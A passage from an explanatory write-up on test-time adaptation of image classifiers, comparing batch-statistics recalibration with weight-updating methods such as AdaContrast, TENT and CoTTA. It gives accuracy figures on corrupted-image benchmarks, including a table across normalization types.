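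Sójka and colleagues also measured recalibration without weight updates, using the statistics of each batch of 64 images. This raised average accuracy on these four datasets from 41.4% to 51.1%. The best frozen-teacher method, AdaContrast, reached 57.1%, so recalibration alone gave about three fifths of AdaContrast's improvement. But on DomainNet126, recalibration left accuracy almost unchanged (54.7% before and 54.4% after), and AdaContrast's 9.7-point gain came from updating the weights.

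The four methods in the study normally use teachers that change over time. Used this way, they averaged between 47.2% and 51.2% accuracy over these long sequences. Recalibration alone beat three of them and nearly matched the fourth, CoTTA. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's accuracy fell to 20.1%, compared with 79.1% for recalibration alone.

The frozen-teacher version of AdaContrast also works without batch normalization, though usually with smaller gains. The learning rates in this comparison were the best ones according to the test labels, so the gains are optimistic:

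| Network | Normalization | Test set | No adaptation (%) | AdaContrast with a frozen teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | Batch | ImageNet-C | 21.1 | 42.7 |
| Vision transformer | Layer | ImageNet-C | 39.8 | 43.5 |
| Swin transformer | Layer | ImageNet-C | 28.3 | 30.9 |
| ConvNeXt | Layer | ImageNet-C | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-26 | Group | CIFAR-10-C | 67.3 | 79.6 |

The batch-normalized ResNeXt-50 started far behind the vision transformer and nearly caught up. Recalibration probably explains much of this gain, since it was available only to the ResNeXt-50. But the group-normalized ResNet-26 gained 12.3 points without it, so weight updates alone can also recover a lot of accuracy.
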